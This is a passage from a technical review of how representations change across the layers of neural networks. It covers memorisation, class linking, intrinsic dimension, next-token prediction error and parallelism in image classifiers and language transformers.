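Stephenson and colleagues confirmed this by resetting one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting the last convolutional layer, while leaving the three layers above it unchanged, restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its best value. Much of the memorisation therefore depended on that layer.

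Memorisation starts late because the features shared by correctly labelled images dominate the gradient until the network has learned them. Near the beginning of training, the gradient for a class averages the features of all the images with that label. If 250 correctly labelled images share a feature and each contributes +1, the total is 250. If another 250 images have random labels, their contributions vary in sign and add up to only about 16 (√250).

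The location of memorisation is harder to explain. Stephenson and colleagues found that gradients in the early layers became small only well after memorisation, so weak gradients do not seem to explain it. The weights of the early layers also took longer to settle than those of the later layers, even though the geometry of the early layers changed less. The sudden onset of memorisation with depth remains unexplained.

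When Ansuini and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with all the labels shuffled, the intrinsic dimension of its representations increased in the later layers, whereas the relabelled clouds in VGG-16 decreased in effective dimension. The results probably differ because the two measures respond to different effects of memorisation. To fit random labels, a network has to move similar images apart, which raises the dimension estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. It can still bring images with the same assigned label together along the few directions a linear readout uses, which would lower their effective dimension.

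### Linked classes

Classes can also interlock like two links of a chain, in a way that stretching and bending cannot undo. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, prove that a network must unlink such classes before a linear readout can separate them. If a hyperplane lay between two closed loops, each could shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, which is impossible while they are linked. Activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU and tanh, cannot unlink the loops if every layer has three units, however many layers there are. They preserve the order of points along each coordinate, so one loop cannot pass through the other. A network this narrow needs a fold, such as the absolute value that helped to compute parity. A ReLU layer with a skip connection can produce this fold because |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x). Attention can also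 fold the data, as can an activation function that both falls and rises, such as GELU. Adding one unit per layer also removes the obstacle. In experiments with two thickened rings, three-unit ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy, while the best runs with GELU or skip connections reached 100%. The evidence from photographs is weaker, because Ren and Lim detected links between CIFAR-10 classes after reducing the images to three dimensions, and these links may not exist among the full images. For deer and dogs, which appeared linked, eight-layer networks without skip connections reached 90.1% to 90.8% accuracy with activation functions that fold and 87.4% to 89.6% with those that do not. There was almost no gap for frogs and ships, which rarely appeared linked.

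## Transformers for language and vision

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, differs from an image classifier in how its layers change the representation and in what it learns to predict. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activities for each one. Its layers are called blocks, and each has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and the MLP, a small network with one hidden layer, then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

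h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. Image transformers work in the same way, with patches of the image as tokens.

In the linear networks, each layer multiplied the strength of a mode by a constant factor, but blocks that add to a running total do not necessarily do this. Suppose the part of the vector that encodes a label starts with length 1, and each of four blocks adds 1 to it. The blocks then multiply its length by 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25. To double it every time, they would have to add 1, 2, 4 and 8. The part that encodes the input keeps its length unless a block cancels it, so input alignment can fall because other parts have grown, with no loss of information about the input.

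### What counts as the target

An image classifier predicts one fixed label for each image, whereas a language model usually predicts the next token at every position in a text. Each token is therefore the target at one position and the input at the next.

The next token is also partly random, which limits how high target alignment can go. Suppose a text has many kinds of context, and each kind has k equally likely continuations that no other kind shares. A model can predict as well as possible with only one representation for each kind of context. A layer with these representations has a target alignment of about 1/√k if the target is the token that actually came next, which is 0.71 for two continuations and 0.32 for ten. If the target is the probability of each continuation, the same layer has an alignment of 1.

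The choice of target can even reverse the trend with depth. Mamou and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They took 80 common words, treated 50 occurrences of each as a class cloud, and measured manifold capacity. When they hid the word, making it the target, and used the representation at the gap, capacity increased with depth. The clouds became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated, as in image classifiers. When they left the word visible, capacity was highest at the input, which already contained the word, and fell with depth.

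In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) found a similar contrast in four larger models. They used each layer's representation of a token to predict that token, the one before it and the two after it. Errors increased with depth for the current and previous tokens but decreased for the next two. The layers of a language model therefore move from input to target, as a classifier's do, when the target is a future token.

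### Prediction error from layer to layer

He and Su's main measure was the prediction residual, the share of the variance in the next token that a linear regression on a layer's activities fails to explain. They found that

R_ℓ ≈ ρ^(ℓ−1) · R₁

where R_ℓ is the residual at layer ℓ and ρ is a constant slightly below 1. The correlation between log R and layer number was about −0.98 or stronger in a wide range of transformers and in two other architectures, RWKV and Mamba. As in classifiers, training produced the pattern. In one model with a billion parameters, it appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps, and before training the residual could even rise with depth. He and Su conclude that every layer contributes equally to prediction, much as they had found for class separation in image networks.

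These correlations are weaker evidence for a constant factor than they appear. In GPT-1, which has 12 layers, ρ is about 0.993, so the residual falls by only 7% between the first layer and the last. If each layer removed the same amount, the factor would fall only from 0.9932 to 0.9927, and the plot would look just as straight.

The regression also treats the next token as a number, its position in the model's vocabulary list. When He and Su shuffled the list, the residual still tended to fall, but the law was no longer clear. They suggest that the usual method of building a vocabulary puts tokens in a meaningful order. Since that method adds frequent fragments first, the regression may partly measure how well a layer predicts whether the next token is common or rare. For most results, they also used whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation for the model.

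Separation fuzziness, the measure behind He and Su's earlier law, also decreased with depth in language models, but not by a clear constant factor. They give two possible reasons: a vocabulary usually has more tokens than a layer has units, and the same context can lead to different tokens. Both conditions also prevent the usual form of neural collapse. K evenly spread class means need K − 1 dimensions, so a layer with 4,096 units has too few dimensions for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

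Another way to measure prediction error is to apply the model's own output layer to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) uses it to calculate −log p for each layer, where p is the probability given to the true next token. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that the correct token usually appears around the middle layers and that later layers raise its probability. But the output layer was trained only on the last layer's output, so an early layer could contain the answer in a form that the output layer cannot use. A regression fitted separately to each layer avoids this problem.

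### Where intrinsic dimension peaks

The intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations rises and then falls across its layers, as it does in image networks. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 32 layers each. They gave the models passages of 20 tokens and recorded the last token's vector, the only one that can contain information about the whole passage. They estimated intrinsic dimension with an extension of TwoNN that uses more distant neighbours.

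In four of the five models, the main peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak came near the last layer. Shuffling the words of the text kept the dimension low in every layer, and untrained models had no peak, so the main peak depends on learned structure.

Cheng and colleagues then trained classifiers on each layer to see what the peak layers encode. Accuracy at judging sentence length fell sharply from about the start of the peak. Classifiers that detected scrambled word order or an out-of-place word reached roughly their best accuracy during the peak and stayed there. So did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. Accuracy at detecting particular words fell in the early layers but tended to recover after the peak, perhaps because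 the model was preparing to output a specific word.

Image classifiers discard variation within each class after their peak, but grammar and meaning remained readable in the language models. Keeping this information is useful in a language model because both grammar and meaning help predict the next word.

The early rise may also have a different cause. Schulte and Rügamer proved that true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from layer to layer, but their proof applies to a layer's whole output, which in a transformer consists of the vectors of all the tokens. The last token's vector can still gain dimensions, because attention brings in information from the rest of the passage. The peak could therefore be partly real even if the peak in image networks is not.

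The peak tended to start earlier in models that predicted text better (rank correlation of 0.65 between starting layer and prediction error), but the 15 data points come from only five models, each measured on three text collections.

Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that a layer's intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the layer predicted activity in brain areas that process language. They propose that a model first builds an abstract description of the text, up to the peak in intrinsic dimension, and then turns to predicting the next token. This and He and Su's finding of equal contributions could both be true despite the apparent conflict, because the regression measures only information about the next token, which can build up steadily while the rest of the representation changes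 in phases.

### Compression in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite result in *Layer by Layer*. They calculated the entropy of the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix built from the tokens in a single prompt. In models trained to predict the next token, the middle layers were strongly compressed, so a few directions accounted for most of the variation. BERT changed less with depth. Image transformers that predict an image piece by piece had the same dip in entropy as the next-token models, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective rather than the type of data.

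*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites work by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that traces this compression to massive activations, extremely large values in the residual stream. To see how strong their effect can be, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The exponential of the entropy, which counts the directions in effective use, is then 100. If one vector grows to length 100, the count drops to 1.1, even though the other 99 vectors have not changed.

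The middle layers can have both low entropy and high intrinsic dimension because the two were measured differently. Skean and colleagues measured entropy across all the tokens of one prompt, so a single very large vector could dominate the result. Cheng and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between close neighbours among the last tokens of many passages. A very large vector elsewhere in a passage would not directly affect those distances.

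### Which layer is most useful

Skean and colleagues also tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle.

Part of this advantage could be luck. If a model had 24 equally good layers and the scores were slightly noisy, the last layer would come first in only about one task out of 24. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Reading Between the Layers* by choosing the layer without using its score. Their rule uses only the geometry of unlabelled examples and a mild preference for layers about four fifths of the way through the model. Over 383 evaluations of encoder models, which read a whole text at once, the layers it chose beat the last layer by 1.2 percentage points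 on average (95% interval 0.85 to 1.54). Picking the best layer with hindsight would have gained 3.0 points. The last layer was the best in 23.5% of the evaluations.

In the full study of 25 fairly small models and 13 datasets, the best layer depended on the task and on how Batra and colleagues summarised each text. It was in the first third of the network in 61% of cases when they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, and in the last third in 67% of cases when they used the vector of a special summary token. Averaging can work well in early layers because they still represent individual words, whereas the summary token collects enough information from the text only after many rounds of attention.

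The training objective also affects which layer works best. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) compares video and multimodal models. Qwen3-VL, which was trained to produce representations for other uses, did best at its last layer, but PE-AV Large recognised actions in videos about three percentage points better from its first video layer than from its default output. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) argues that final layers often specialise too much in the training objective, and that the best representation usually combines several intermediate layers chosen for the task.

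These results agree with the tunnel effect in image classifiers, where the last layers are best for the trained labels but often worse for other tasks. Most practical tasks for a language model also differ from its training task, which is predicting the next token.

### A hidden rule in a reversal task

The parallelism score and CCGP can measure how a language model represents a variable that its prediction depends on but that it never has to output. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses them this way in a task that resembles the rule-switching experiments on monkeys. A model receives one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and has to answer left or right. The text then gives the correct answer and its reward. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct answer for every word reverses without warning.

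The task has the structure of XOR, because neither the word nor the current rule (the context) predicts the answer on its own. A model that has inferred the reversal can answer correctly for a word it has not yet seen under the new rule. Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 Llama and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters). They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first such word was above chance.

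They divided each network into thirds by depth, leaving out the input embedding and the last layer. The table shows how each third represented the context just before a new word appeared. The first number in each cell is for sessions without inference, and the second for sessions with it.

| Part of the network | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.17, 0.23 |
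| Middle third | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.75, 0.81 | 0.37, 0.46 |
| Upper third | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.93 | 0.56, 0.66 |

All three measures rise from each third to the next, with no sign of a peak in the middle. But thirds are too coarse to rule out a peak within the upper layers, and omitting the last layer hides any drop at the end. The parallelism score rises in nearly equal steps on its own scale and the arctanh scale of the linear theory, so these figures cannot test the interpolation law.

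Once the word had appeared, a linear classifier could tell any two words apart with about 99% accuracy in every third of the layers. Parallelism was also high, between 0.88 and 0.97, meaning that the difference between two words pointed in nearly the same direction under both rules. The upper layers therefore represented the context more clearly without losing the word's identity, and a model needs both to choose its answer.

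In a separate analysis of the period after the word appeared, context decoding in the upper third of the layers was 0.88 in sessions with inference and 0.70 in sessions without. In the middle third, it was 0.71 in both.

Larger models showed inference more often, so comparing sessions with and without inference partly compares large models with small ones. But within the sessions that showed inference, Zeng and Wang also found weaker context geometry on error trials than on correct trials, and model size is less likely to explain that difference.

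They then changed the geometry directly by fine-tuning the models with a loss that made the directions for context, answer and reward parallel across conditions, without training them to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. When they applied the loss to only one third of the network, accuracy on the first unseen word rose by 21 percentage points for the upper third, 17 for the middle and 5 for the lower, though the gain for the lower third was not statistically significant.

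This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the loss used the true context of every trial. It may have helped by teaching the models to recognise the context, and parallel directions may not have been necessary. A loss that makes the context easy to decode without making its direction parallel would be a useful control. Ordinary fine-tuning on sequences from the task, with no geometric loss, raised the share of sessions with inference to 76% and also increased the context's parallelism and CCGP, mostly in the middle and upper layers.

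### Removing an activation function

Yang and colleagues tested two predictions of their theory on transformers. The first is that parallelism increases with depth. They gave DINOv3, a 24-block image transformer, the same 3dshapes images as before and averaged the vectors of all the patches. The parallelism score for shape rose layer by layer, as it had in their small image networks. DINOv3 was trained without labels, so the rise does not depend on having shape as an explicit target.

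The second prediction comes from the attenuation law. If activation functions weaken parallelism in transformers too, removing one should strengthen it. Yang and colleagues replaced the activation function (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU) in a block's MLP with the identity, which passes its input through unchanged, and measured the residual stream immediately after the block. They changed nothing else and did not retrain the network. In DINOv3, the change raised or preserved the parallelism of shape at every layer.

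For language, they used Gemma 4 E2B, an open Google model with 35 blocks, and changed only the last one. They studied 18 bilingual concepts, such as the direction from an English word to its Spanish translation, using 80 word pairs for each. The parallelism score was the average cosine between the difference vectors of two word pairs. They also trained a linear classifier on 40 of the pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested it on the remaining 40.

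| Measure, averaged over 18 concepts | Original model | GELU removed from the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Accuracy on unseen word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Parallelism increased for all 18 concepts. Accuracy improved or stayed the same for 17 and dropped from 85.0% to 83.8% for the other, French and Spanish.

A classifier can be right 94% of the time with a parallelism score of only 0.2 because it learns from many word pairs. Averaging 40 difference vectors keeps what they share, while much of what is specific to each word cancels out. If the vectors have equal length and a pairwise cosine of 0.207, their average has a cosine of 0.43 with the difference vector of a new pair. Raising the pairwise cosine to 0.242 increases this only to 0.47, which is consistent with the small gain in accuracy.

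The direction of these results agrees with the attenuation law, but the proof does not cover GELU. In a transformer, the MLP's output passes through another weight matrix and is added to the outputs of earlier blocks. The last block may also perform computations specific to choosing the next token, and disrupting them in any way might make translation directions more parallel. Deleting the block's entire MLP would help separate the two explanations. If parallelism rose just as much, the gain would not be specific to the activation function.
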